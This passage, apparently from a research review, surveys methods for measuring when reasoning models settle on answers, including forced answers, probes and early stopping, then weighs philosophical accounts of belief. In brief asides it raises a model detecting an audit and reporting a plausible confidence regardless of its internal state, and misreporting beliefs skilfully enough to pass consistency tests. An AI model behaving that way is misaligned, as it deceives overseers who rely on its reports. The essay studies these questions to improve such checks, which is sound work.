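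Li and colleagues classify 58.0% of 168,302 mismatch events as "confabulated steps", which they interpret as text written after the answer had settled. Their rule requires only that the readout and the text disagree and that the readout changes by less than 0.02. A readout that stays near zero after the text has stated the answer would also qualify. About 85% of the confabulated steps came from traces where the readout did not reach the answer at least two steps before the text did.

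The leading answer never changed in the 1,704 of these steps that were checked more closely. This is weak evidence that the text had no effect, since the steps were selected because the readout barely moved.

Their truncation test compares different cuts in the same trace. They took 2,088 traces with confabulated steps but no other strong type of mismatch, and cut each one at the confabulated step where the readout's probability for the correct answer was highest. Forced answers there were 2.8 percentage points more accurate than at a neighbouring step and 7.8 points more accurate than at a random one. But choosing the cut by the correct answer's probability biases the comparison in its favour. The test also compares cuts only with each other, so it doesn't show how accuracy would have changed if the model had finished reasoning.

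The effect depended heavily on the task. Compared with a neighbouring cut, accuracy was 8.0 points higher on a logical deduction task, but 0.3 points lower on MATH-500 and 0.6 points lower on GPQA-Diamond. Both decreases are consistent with no difference. Li and colleagues accept that on such tasks the model may still be working out the answer at these steps.

In a second test, they kept the whole trace but replaced one confabulated step with text of the same length from another trace. Over 1,733 traces, accuracy fell by 0.2 points, compared with about 2 points when they replaced a neighbouring or random step. They conclude that the model ignores the confabulated text. But the average combines large effects in opposite directions. Replacing the confabulated step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA, a logic task, and raised it by 9.7 points on a task that involves tracking shuffled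 objects.

To test whether the readout detects something the model uses, they also altered the activations along d, the direction that corresponds to the answer's token:

h ← h − α(h · d)d.

With α = 1, this removes the component along d. They tried values up to α = 10, which reverses the component and makes it nine times as large, and reported results for the value that changed the answer's probability most. For a 32-billion-parameter distilled model on ProsQA, 11 of 20 answers switched between correct and incorrect. Some outputs degenerated into repeated fragments of the answer, so part of the effect was general damage. The model's output clearly depends on this direction, but that does not show when the model chose the answer.

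The estimate of when a model commits to an answer depends partly on the readout method. A tuned lens, which adds a learned correction at each layer, matched the logit lens on at least 99.2% of steps in four set-ups. Patchscopes, which translates activations into text, matched the logit lens on about 75%. In nearly all the mismatches, Patchscopes produced the correct answer and the logit lens did not.

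Reasoning text can be useful even when its agreement with the readout is very low. On ProsQA, the models almost never answered correctly without reasoning, but were right more than 94% of the time with it.

### Training a model to write less after the correct answer

In *Drop the Act* (May 2026), Parekh and Goyal place commitment at the first prefix whose forced answer is correct. They call everything after that prefix performative, regardless of the model's final answer.

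In the invented sequence of forced answers from earlier (C, C, B, C, D, D, D, D for zero to seven sentences), the commitment point depends on which answer is correct. If D is correct, commitment comes at sentence 4. If C is correct, it comes at sentence 1, and the passage in which the model switches from C to D counts as performative even though it changed the answer. If A is correct, there is no commitment point, and the trace gets a performative score of zero by convention.

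Parekh and Goyal train a probe to recognise performative steps, then use it during reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem eight times, and an attempt with a high average probe score earns no reward, even if its answer is right. The table compares this training with ordinary training. "Flagged" is the share of reasoning that the probe scores above 0.9.

| Task | Flagged, ordinary → filtered | Accuracy, ordinary → filtered | Change in reasoning length |
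|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.6% → 0.0% | 77.8% → 83.0% | −19% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 26.7% → 7.6% | 21.4% → 18.3% | −4% |
| ToolUse | 52.7% → 46.8% | 52.9% → 55.9% | −18% |
| MMLU-Redux | 1.6% → 0.8% | 62.4% → 62.4% | +5% |

The 100% reduction on GSM8K is a fall from three flagged traces in 500 to none. The drop on LiveCodeBench is much larger, from 35 flagged traces in 131 to 10. GPT-4.1, a separate judge that was not given the probe's scores, also rated more LiveCodeBench traces as faithful after the filtered training, 73 out of 100 compared with 49. These traces became only 4% shorter, so the training did not simply delete a long, useless ending.

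Accuracy on LiveCodeBench depends on when and how the researchers measure it. Accuracy peaked higher during filtered training (37% compared with 30%), but the model solved fewer problems at the end (24 compared with 28). Each condition had only one training run, so differences this small could be due to chance.

Parekh and Goyal also find that highly performative LiveCodeBench traces are more often correct, and interpret the extra text as a display of confidence. Their definition contributes to this pattern, because a trace that never yields a correct forced answer scores zero for performativity.

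If a model is trained to write less after reaching the answer and stays accurate, it evidently does not need much of that text. But the training also changes the earlier reasoning, so the result does not show that the later text had no effect in the original model.

### Decisions to refuse or comply

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (June 2026), Ri, Panigrahi and Arora study whether models refuse a request, a decision that requires no calculation. They gave four open-weight models 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 benign ones, and used additional benign requests for the probe experiments. A linear probe on the activation at the first reasoning token predicted refusals with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, while the text of that token alone predicted almost nothing.

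They then cut the traces at several points and sampled eight final responses from each prefix. If q is the share of refusals, their measure of variation is

V = 4q(1 − q),

which is 0 when all the responses agree and 1 when they split evenly. V averaged less than 0.2 after the first fifth of the reasoning, about what a 95-to-5 split would give. Ri and colleagues conclude that later thinking rarely changes the decision.

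That conclusion depends on whether the model resumed its reasoning after the cut. If it did, q estimates R, and a low V leaves little room for later change. But a related experiment cut the trace and then forced a final answer. If the responses here were also forced, a low V shows only that the forced responses from each prefix agree with each other. A model that always refused when forced to answer after 20% of its reasoning, and always complied when forced after 80%, would have a V of zero at both points.

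Ri and colleagues also looked for places where the text swung between refusing and complying. They sampled 100 final responses before and after each swing, and 71–92% of the swings made no statistically significant difference. About three-quarters occurred when at least 95% of responses already went one way. But with 100 responses on each side, the test would usually miss a change of 10 percentage points from an even split. Of the swings that had a significant effect, 87–98% moved the decision in the direction the text suggested.

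Turning thinking on changed the majority decision for 3–30% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. No model improved on both harmful and benign requests. Three became more likely to comply, and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse. Thinking therefore affected some decisions, but it didn't make the models better at telling harmful requests from benign ones.

Added text could also change the decision. Inserting a question about possible harm up to three times during the reasoning reduced Olmo-3-7B's compliance with harmful requests from 70.6% to 32.5%, but raised its refusals of benign ones from 21.2% to 44.9%. Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests fell much less, from 86.9% to 80.8%.

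### Commitment points across studies

The studies use different readings and rules, and they include different traces.

| Study | Reading | Rule or threshold | Questions or traces included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues | Forced answer | Last change, after smoothing | Four-option and single-token answers | 43–52% of Qwen3-4B's reasoning comes later |
| Shen and colleagues | Five sampled forced answers | First cut where four match the final answer | 50 arithmetic word problems | Median 73% of the way through, or 3% with a hint |
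| Zhang and colleagues | Preference between two worded verdicts | δ of at least 2 and no later switch | Parity of a sum, fixed template | 17–20 tokens before the verdict |
| Boppana and colleagues | Attention probe | 95% confidence | Four-option questions | 33–68% of R1's tokens come later |
| Scalena and colleagues | Forced-answer confidence | Largest single rise | Only traces where reasoning helped | 13–23% of the way through for Gemma, 43–68% for GPT-OSS-20B |
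| Li and colleagues | Logit lens | Correct answer above 0.3 | Seven benchmarks, right and wrong answers | Readout and text agree on 61.9% of steps |
| Parekh and Goyal | Forced answer | First correct answer | Traces with no correct forced answer score zero | Ordinary training leaves 0.6–53% flagged by a probe |
| Ri and colleagues | Repeated final responses | No fixed point; variation measured at each cut | Harmful and benign requests | Variation below 0.2 after a fifth of the reasoning |

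The percentages therefore measure different quantities. Wang and Zhu report the share of tokens after commitment, using another definition that depends on whether the model can recover the answer from a prefix. A fair comparison would require applying all the definitions to the same traces, including some where the model was right from the start and some where it ended up wrong.

### What early stopping can check

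Early stopping checks the readings against the correct answers rather than against another reading. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to recognise when the forced answer had become final, and used it to stop GPT-OSS-20B early. On MATH-500, stopping at the probe's first signal kept 89% of full accuracy and saved 39% of the tokens. Waiting for five signals in a row kept 98% and saved 26%. Cutting every trace at a fixed fraction of its length was worse, with accuracy falling from 80% to as low as 57%.

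The same probe was less reliable on logic puzzles, where it saved only 6% and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%. It may have stopped some traces before the boundary. A service can't prevent this by locating the boundary directly, because the largest rise in confidence can be identified only after the trace is complete.

These results support the claim that a prefix is often enough, but average accuracy can hide changes to individual answers. If later reasoning corrected five answers in a hundred and made five correct answers wrong, stopping early would change ten answers but leave accuracy the same. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, most of the answers affected by stopping early were ones that later reasoning would have corrected.

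Accuracy also doesn't measure every use of the later text. Scalena and colleagues point out that this text may help the model judge its own confidence or handle follow-up questions. And on a benchmark where the model makes few mistakes, its checks have few errors to catch.

Zhou and colleagues tested this more directly by planting a mistake and letting the model continue. The model usually recovered the right answer if it could keep reasoning, but not if it had to answer immediately.

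## Is there a stable belief for the readings to agree on?

Suppose a model's forced answer at some prefix is B, but most of its resampled continuations end in C. This disagreement shows that at least one reading is wrong only if both measure the same belief. Comparisons like this require a belief that survives the interruption, stays the same however researchers ask about it, and persists from the prefix to the final answer. If any of these conditions fails, the two readings can disagree even though both are accurate.

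### Does the belief survive the interruption?

Asking the question in a copy of the prefix leaves the original reasoning undisturbed, but keeping the answers in the context causes problems. *From Drift to Coherence* had models answer the same question many times in a row. Their answers drifted at first and settled only after enough repetitions.

Even in a fresh copy, the model computes its answer after reading the question, and the wording of a forcing suffix can change that answer. The same problem affects questions about confidence. In *How LLM Beliefs Change During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (June 2025), Sondej, Kašpárek and colleagues set out to track a model's beliefs as it solved a logical problem, hoping to learn which parts of a trace influence the answer and which only sound plausible. According to *Exploring Belief States in LLM Chains of Thought*, they generate part of a trace,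 cut it off and ask the model how confident it is in the final answer.

If the stated confidence jumps after a particular step, that step may have changed the model's belief, or the model may have had no settled confidence until the question made it produce one. *Exploring Belief States* raises the further objection that a model could detect the audit and report a plausible number whatever its internal state.

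Probes avoid the question. The same post describes linear probes trained on Gemma 3 27B, using 500 two-option questions. The traces averaged 260 tokens. The probes stayed near chance until the last 40 tokens and matched the model's accuracy only in the last 10. The post concludes that the model probably computes its answer very late. But Boppana and colleagues found that single-token probes could fail on traces where attention probes succeeded, so the information may have been present at other tokens. *Measuring Beliefs of Language Models During Chain of Thought* also reports that preliminary experiments could not detect belief tracking in older models without reasoning training.

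### One number behind sixteen answers

The best evidence that different questions can draw on a common state comes from Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026). They gave each model 16 different prompts about each case, some asking for a probability or a rating and others for a decision. The cases, 500 of each kind, were patients who might need a test for kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict.

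For each case, they assume that a single number z between 0 and 1 lies behind all 16 answers. On average, the probability the model states equals z. For a yes-or-no decision j,

log-odds of yes = αⱼ + βⱼ · log(z / (1 − z)), with βⱼ > 0.

The constants αⱼ and βⱼ depend on the prompt but not on the case, so a higher z must always make "yes" more likely. This restriction gives the theory some content, because without any restriction a single number could encode arbitrary behaviour.

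Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80–95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions. Weaker models' answers were much harder to predict.

A single stated probability was nearly as informative as all the other answers together. For the best models, it recovered over 90% of the predictive power, measured above chance. For example, if all the other answers ranked 90% of pairs correctly and the stated probability alone ranked 87%, the share would be

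(0.87 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) ≈ 93%.

These results show that the answers vary together across cases, but this could happen without the model storing z anywhere. A patient's age and medical history would influence all 16 answers even if the model assessed the patient from scratch each time. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. Their questions also involve judgement about uncertain events. In a calculation such as 17 × 24, a forced answer may be an intermediate result, so one number may not explain the readings as well.

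### Agreement in order but not in value

A common state does not guarantee that two readings give the same number. Smolin and Wilder tested this by presenting the same decision in three ways. One prompt told the model to act if the probability exceeded a threshold. Another gave the relative costs of the two kinds of error, and a third offered a bet. Suppose the bet wins r points if the event happens and loses one point otherwise. A model that believes the event has probability p should accept if

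p · r − (1 − p) > 0, which means p > 1 / (r + 1).

With r = 4, the threshold is 20%, so the bet should lead to the same decisions as an instruction to act above 20%.

GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models illustrated, came closest to following the instructed thresholds in all three versions. Weaker models used different thresholds for different versions and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet. Their decisions still followed z, so the wording seems to have changed how they turned a belief into an action more than it changed the belief.

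The same could be true of readings taken partway through a trace. Two methods might rank a set of prefixes in the same order by how much they favour an answer, but give different probabilities at every prefix. Researchers who compare only the probabilities would find disagreement, although a simple rescaling might remove it.

### Do stated probabilities account for a model's choices?

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, February 2026) reports a stricter test of whether a stated probability contains everything the model uses to choose. Models estimated the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate context, chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability is the belief behind the choice, then among patients with the same stated probability, the choice should give no further information about who has the condition.

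In an invented example of a failure, a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of illness, and 30 of them are ill, so its estimates are accurate on average. It diagnoses illness in 40 of the patients, of whom 20 (50%) are ill, and rules it out in the other 60, of whom 10 (about 17%) are ill. The diagnoses evidently reflect information that the stated probabilities leave out.

Yamin and colleagues also require that choices move in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. They prove that if both conditions hold, the model's behaviour is indistinguishable from that of a nearly rational agent who believes the stated probabilities. The proof doesn't require knowing what the agent values. But a model that misreported its beliefs skilfully enough could also meet both conditions.

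In all 16 tested combinations of four model set-ups and four diagnostic tasks, the model's choices contained information beyond its stated probabilities. The amount was fairly small for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Adding the choice to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by 5–6% on average for these models, and by 15% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. Choices clearly moved in a consistent direction in nine combinations and clearly did not in one.

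The failures are consistent with a single belief, because random error in the stated probability would also produce them. Suppose a model's belief about a patient is 40%, but it states 30% on one run. Its choice in another run still depends on the 40%, so the choice contains information that the stated probability lacks. Smolin and Wilder allowed for such errors by inferring z from many answers. When they applied the same test to z, the choices of capable models usually contained little extra information.

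Stated probabilities can also guide choices without being consistent with each other. Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability of illness with one fact about the patient withheld, then for the probability given each value that fact might take. The average of the later estimates, weighted by the probability the model gave each value, should equal the original estimate. The models' stated probabilities often broke this rule, whereas R follows a similar rule by definition. Models that did well on the tests of choices did not necessarily do well on this test.

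### When the format changes the result

*Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (Joshi, 2026) gives a clearer case of the question affecting the reading. The study uses a chess variant in which each player can secretly move royal status from one piece to another. At each turn, the model estimates which of its opponent's pieces is royal, and the game engine records which piece it actually is.

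Joshi first asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for a complete probability distribution. When the model had to list every live piece itself, only 24.6% of its responses early in the game were usable, compared with 90.4% when it named a few candidates and gave the remaining probability to "other". Joshi then supplied the list of pieces and asked for probabilities in the same order. In the three positions that allowed a useful comparison, reordering the list changed the answers 2 to 15 times as much as repeating the question did.

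Attaching each probability to a named piece helped, but the order of the list still mattered. Two responses to the same position with the list in a different order differed by an average total-variation distance of 0.18, so about 18% of the probability moved from some pieces to others. Some of that may be sampling noise.

The overall result also depended on the set-up. Joshi scored each estimate p for a named piece by its squared error, (p − y)², where y is 1 if the piece is royal and 0 if not. He then subtracted the error that spreading probability evenly over all live pieces would give, so a positive score means that the model did worse than this even guess.

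| Set-up, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | +0.070 | 0.043 to 0.094 |
| Original set-up, new games | +0.053 | 0.033 to 0.071 |
| Rebuilt set-up, same day as the new games | +0.010 | −0.004 to 0.023 |

The original result was replicated on new games, but most of the deficit disappeared when Joshi rebuilt the set-up. A reading can therefore be repeatable in one format and still disagree with a reading of the same model in another.

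The format of the question may not be the main cause of the change. The rebuilt set-up asked for the move and the belief in separate calls instead of one, but it also turned on thinking and changed four other things. Joshi changed all six together and does not attribute the difference to any one of them. The set-ups also produced different games and different shares of usable responses, so the two scores come from different sets of positions.

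### Four forecasts from one prefix

Whether a belief persists to the final answer depends partly on what the model has yet to generate, and *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (October 2026) treats persistence as something to forecast. Its method, BELT, trains one probe to predict four labels at each prefix: whether the forced answer is correct (Now), whether the final answer will be correct (End), whether the answer will be correct at some later cut or at the end (Later), and whether the forced and final answers match (Same).

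The researchers cut each training trace at regular intervals, forced an answer at every cut and used the results as labels. The invented cases below show how the labels differ when the correct answer is 408.

| Forced answer now | Forced answer later | Final answer | Now | End | Later | Same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340 | 408 | 408 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 408 | 418 | 418 | Yes | No | No | No |
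| 340 | 408 | 418 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 418 | 418 | 418 | No | No | No | Yes |
| 408 | 398 | 408 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the first row, the model corrects itself, and in the second, it changes a correct answer to a wrong one. In the third, it reaches the correct answer partway through but ends with a wrong one. The answer in the fourth row is stable but wrong. In the last row, Same is "yes" even though the answer changed in between, so a match between the answer at a prefix and the final answer does not show that the model held that answer throughout.

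Same can add information to Now and End because a probe makes its forecasts before the outcome is known. Suppose it gives Now and End a probability of 50% each. The model might be certain to keep its current answer, which has an even chance of being right, or certain to switch between two answers, one of which is right. Same would be 100% in the first case and 0% in the second, and more reasoning could improve the answer only in the second. Once a trace is finished, Same adds information only if both answers are wrong, because two correct answers must match and a correct answer must differ from a wrong one.

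### What the last two forecasts add

BELT uses the forecasts to decide when to stop. It scores each trace as 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty λ for every token. At λ = 0.00002, a thousand tokens lower the average score as much as a two-percentage-point drop in accuracy. The table shows the average score for Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics benchmarks outside the training data, with probes trained on different sets of forecasts.

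| Forecasts | λ = 0.000002 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now, End | 0.7451 | 0.7307 | 0.7067 | 0.6586 | 0.5820 |
| Now, End, Later | 0.7448 | 0.7304 | 0.7065 | 0.6585 | 0.5853 |
| Now, End, Same | 0.7459 | 0.7313 | 0.7068 | 0.6648 | 0.5882 |
| All four | 0.7454 | 0.7310 | 0.7072 | 0.6660 | 0.5851 |

Adding Same to Now and End raised the score at every value of λ, but by less than 0.001 at the three lowest. At λ = 0.00002 the gain was 0.0062, equivalent to about 310 tokens per question. Adding Later helped only at the highest λ. It was more useful when the researchers limited how much accuracy the method could lose, saving an extra 1.7 to 2.0 percentage points of tokens. These are averages over three training runs, and the smallest differences may be due to chance.

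Using all its forecasts, BELT cut token use by 41% for Qwen3-1.7B and 51% for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model without lowering average accuracy. Its forecasts therefore contain useful information about whether an answer will last. But BELT describes persistence as varying from one prefix to the next, which is hard to reconcile with assuming that answers persist at every prefix.

The labels also depend on how the researchers obtained the answers. The Now labels come from forced answers, so they include any errors the suffix introduces. Some final answers were forced too. In 10–16% of Qwen3-1.7B's completed test traces, the reasoning ended without a readable answer, so the researchers opened an answer box and let the model fill it in.

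### Beliefs that shift as context accumulates

New text may also change a model's belief. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (November 2025), Geng, Chen and colleagues asked models for their position on an issue, gave them a task, and then asked again. In some tasks, two models debated a moral dilemma or a safety question for up to ten rounds. In others, a model read long political texts or did its own research on political figures. The researchers also checked whether the model's actions changed, such as which tool it chose when each tool implied a position.

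The table gives the percentage of positions that changed.

| Model | Debate, stated | Debate, actions | Reading, stated | Reading, actions | Research, stated | Research, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |

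A model's stated positions and its actions could change by different amounts and at different times. After research, GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated positions but 9.9% of its actions. When one model tried to persuade another, stated positions changed within the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

Some of these changes may be noise. If a model picks one of two positions with probability p each time, two independent answers will differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. So noise alone cannot explain why 72.7% of GPT-5's stated positions changed when another model used factual arguments to persuade it. Noise could explain many of the smaller figures, and asking the same question twice with no task in between would show how many.

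Changing position after hearing an argument can also be reasonable. To test whether relevant information caused the shifts, Geng and colleagues masked the sentences most closely related to each question, but this had no consistent effect. With up to 200 sentences masked, Grok 4 still changed 83–90% of its positions on selected questions after reading conservative texts. The general slant of the text may have mattered more than particular facts, although some less obviously relevant sentences could have remained.

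The texts in these experiments came mostly from other authors, whereas a model writes its own trace. Its reasoning can still push its beliefs in one direction. *Martingale Score* tests for this by checking whether a model's beliefs obey the averaging rule that R meets by definition. A model that predictably becomes more confident of whatever it already favoured breaks this rule and is entrenching its view.

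Questions with known answers can make beliefs look more stable than they are. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues point out in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* that skill at the task confounds tests of consistency. A model that is good at arithmetic will give the same correct answer before and after more text, even if it worked the answer out separately each time. Most of the evidence about interrupted traces comes from questions with known answers.

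### Separating noise, revision and the effect of the question

A reading can change for three reasons. The first is sampling noise, where the same prefix and question produce different answers because the program picks tokens at random. The second is real revision, where something in the reasoning changes what the model would answer. The third is a change in the question, which can alter the answer even when the reasoning is identical. Testing for each requires a different set of repeated measurements, all made in fresh copies of the prefix.

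| Keep the same | Vary | What the differences show |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix and question | The random sampling | Sampling noise |
| Prefix | Equivalent wordings, each repeated | Effect of the question, beyond the noise |
| Question | Successive prefixes, each repeated | Change during the reasoning, beyond the noise |

To make the comparison in the second row, Yamin and colleagues asked for each probability again, this time telling the model it would be scored on its squared error. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the new wording changed the answers about as much as repeating the original prompt did, so there was little sign of an effect beyond noise. For Llama 4 Scout, the new wording changed the answers substantially more than repetition did.

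Smolin and Wilder measured change during reasoning with a design close to the third row. For each of 30 cases, they sampled five separate pieces of reasoning and asked for a probability five times after each. They then calculated the share of the variance that came from differences between the pieces of reasoning:

ICC = V(between) / (V(between) + V(within)).

This share, the intraclass correlation, was typically about 0.5 for the two models tested, so about half the variation depended on which reasoning the model had written and the rest was sampling noise. All five pieces of reasoning began from the same question, so the differences between them must have arisen during the reasoning. These differences might reflect a change in the model's assessment or just a phrase in the text that influenced the number it gave.

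To tell these apart, an experimenter can combine the last two rows of the table and ask several equivalent questions at each of several prefixes. Suppose the average answers are as follows, with enough repeats to make the noise negligible:

| Question | Early prefix | Late prefix, case 1 | Late prefix, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How likely is it?" | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Probability inferred from bets | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

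In the first case, the probability implied by the bets is 0.10 below the stated probability at both prefixes, and both rise by 0.20 during the reasoning. This fits a single belief that the model revised, measured on two slightly different scales. In the second case, only the stated probability changes. The model may have repeated a number from its reasoning that didn't affect what it would do.

Smolin and Wilder came close to this design, since they also collected one response to each of their 16 prompts after every piece of reasoning. Answers given after the same piece of reasoning generally predicted each other better than answers given after different pieces. Repeating each prompt several times at successive points in the same trace would provide the missing measurements.

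Forced answers and probes need fewer repeats than stated probabilities. If the experimenter computes F from the model's scores for each option, both F and a probe's prediction are the same every time for a given prefix and suffix. Any change between two cuts must then come from the text added between them, though that text may have changed only how the model responds to the suffix.

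## Which account of belief does each method presuppose?

Forced answers and resampling record a model's behavior, while probes and activation patching study its internal activity. Some philosophers hold that believing something means tending to act and react in certain ways, and others that it requires an internal state of the right kind. A method can therefore give good evidence of belief on one account and weak evidence on another.

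### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, as salt tends to dissolve in water. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, argues that to believe something is just to have enough of the dispositions that people associate with that belief. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so, go to the fridge when they want a beer, infer that there is beer in the house, and feel surprised if they find none. No single one of these dispositions is necessary or sufficient for the belief.

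*Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes belief as "multi-track", the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's term, meaning that it involves many dispositions. A forced answer tests only one of them, the disposition to give an answer on demand. A multiple-choice question tests even less. Schwitzgebel points out that people can often confirm a fact that they can't recall in reply to an open question, as happens to him with the surnames of people he knew at college. Similarly, a model might pick 408 from four options but fail to produce it without them.

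Resampling tests the model's disposition to reach an answer when left alone. This is closer to its ordinary behaviour, but being disposed to reach an answer is different from already believing it. A person about to multiply 17 by 24 on paper will probably come to believe that the answer is 408, but they don't believe it yet.

A model might implicitly believe an answer it hasn't yet written. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes a proposal that people implicitly believe whatever they could swiftly derive from their explicit beliefs. On this proposal, someone who knows there are eight planets also believes there are fewer than eleven. A model computing 17 × 24 that has written "17 × 20 = 340" needs one small product and one addition to reach 408. Because swiftness is a matter of degree, the proposal doesn't settle whether the model already believes the answer is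 408.

Schwitzgebel's account allows for such cases. He describes a mother, Geraldine, who sincerely denies that her son smokes marijuana but becomes suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. He argues that once we know all her dispositions, there is no further fact about what she really believes. A dispositionalist could similarly report that the imaginary model tends to answer 340 when stopped and 408 when allowed to continue, without deciding which answer it really believes.

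Schwitzgebel's account doesn't transfer completely to language models, because some of the dispositions involve conscious experience, such as feeling surprise. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, note that he has since proposed a concept for models, "belief*", that leaves out experience. They measure beliefs only by asking questions, but warn that this gives a narrow view and may not generalise to other tests. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reject the account for people too.

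### Belief as what best explains behaviour

Daniel Dennett's account also starts from behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a system believes something if attributing that belief to it captures a pattern in its behaviour that would otherwise be hard to see. If Heddy boards up her windows, makes certain phone calls and stocks up on food, attributing to her the belief that a hurricane may be coming shows how these actions are related. On this account, her internal structure doesn't matter. *Superficialism about Belief* illustrates this with an imaginary being made of solid balsa wood, which would have a person's beliefs if it always acted as that person would.

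In the 17 × 24 example, if we say the model believes the answer is 340, we can predict its forced answer but not that it keeps calculating. It is better to say that the model believes 17 × 20 is 340 and is still working on the rest. That explains the next lines of the trace, the usual final answer of 408, and the forced answer of 340, which was the only result the model had written. So neither F nor R directly gives the best attribution on Dennett's account.

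An interpreter would also use the full text of the resampled continuations, whereas R only counts their final answers. Even then, two interpretations may fit equally well. When DeepSeek-R1 kept reviewing all four options although a probe strongly favoured one, it might have been undecided, or it might have settled on an answer and been checking it. Dennett accepts that there may sometimes be no fact about which interpretation is right.

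### Belief as an internal representation

The encyclopedia suggests that most contemporary philosophers of mind think believing something typically involves having a mental representation of it. The representation must also play the right role, such as being available for drawing conclusions and making plans. A model that writes "Could it be 418?" must represent 418 in some way, but it need not believe that 418 is the answer.

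Probes and patching fit this account best, though only loosely. A probe tests whether the model has the representation, but the model may not use it. Patching tests for the representation's role, which the patch itself may create.

People also have stored beliefs that they are not actively considering. Someone who finds plaid ties hideous has that belief all the time but rarely thinks about it. A model's "current" belief could mean either a stored belief or one it is actively considering. If researchers force an answer to a history question, the model may retrieve a fact it learned in training that had played no part in its reasoning so far. The forced answer would then reveal a stored belief, but would not show that the model was relying on it at the cut.

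### Why "would answer 408 if asked" does not mean "believes 408"

Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, argues that a disposition can't be defined simply by what would happen in a test, as when we call a glass fragile if it would break when struck. He credits C. B. Martin with refuting this simple analysis. *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* describes its rejection as the standard view today.

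Martin's main example, published in 1994, is a dead wire connected to a machine he calls an electro-fink. *Finkish dispositions* explains that the machine detects when a conductor touches the wire and makes the wire live at that moment. The wire would therefore conduct electricity if touched, although it isn't live beforehand. The machine can also run in reverse, so that a live wire goes dead when touched. Lewis calls a disposition "finkish" if testing it would make it vanish.

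The conditional fallacy, which Robert Shope described in 1978, is the more general mistake of defining a thing's present state by what would happen under some condition, while overlooking that the condition could change that state. Defining belief as "would answer 408 if asked" commits this fallacy, because asking can affect whether the model has an answer.

Suppose a model has not worked out 408 at the cut, but does the addition while it processes the forcing suffix. Like the dead wire, it passes only because the test was run. Lewis's improved definition would still count this case as a disposition. It requires, roughly, that the object already has some internal property which, if kept, would combine with the stimulus to cause the response. The model's weights and its activations at the prefix meet this requirement, so the model is disposed to answer 408. But a pocket calculator is also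 disposed to show 408 when someone enters 17 × 24, and we wouldn't say it believed this beforehand.

Even a correct forced answer might be misleading, because it could match the model's earlier state only by luck. The model might compute 408 when it reads the question, then add 340 and 68 when forced to answer, without using the earlier result. Lewis imagines a similar case, in which striking a glass removes the property that made it fragile but gives it another that makes it fragile in a different way. The glass still breaks, but its original fragility isn't the cause.

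In the opposite case, a model has the answer but fails to give it when interrupted. Unlike the wire that goes dead, the model keeps any answer stored in the activations at the prefix, because the suffix cannot change them. The suffix can only stop the model from using that answer. Philosophers call this masking. An antidote, for example, masks a poison by preventing it from killing without changing the poison itself. The false claims that Zhou and colleagues inserted into traces may have masked correct answers.

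An interruption can also stop a process before it finishes. Lewis adapts Martin's example to a circuit-breaker, which lets some current flow but cuts it off before it can electrocute anyone. Similarly, forcing a model to answer just after "17 × 20 = 340" may interrupt its calculation before it has stored an answer.

For Schwitzgebel, someone's failure to behave as expected doesn't count against a belief if the failure has an excuse. Suppose Joe doesn't mention the beer in his fridge because speaking would set off a bomb. His silence is excused because he would behave as expected without the bomb. A wrong forced answer has a similar excuse if the model answers 408 when asked in other ways at the same prefix. If it answers 340 however researchers ask, and nothing else it does at that point depends on 408, there is little reason to say that it believed 408. Schwitzgebel doubts that any general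 rule can separate excused failures from those that count against a belief, so some cases will remain unclear.

A model can also give an answer for the wrong reason. In another of Lewis's examples, a man who hates styrofoam tears up any styrofoam dish he hears someone strike. The dishes tend to end up broken when struck, but calling them fragile would be misleading at best. Similarly, a model that picks option A whenever it is unsure is disposed to answer A regardless of the option's content.

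### Four criteria for a belief inside the model

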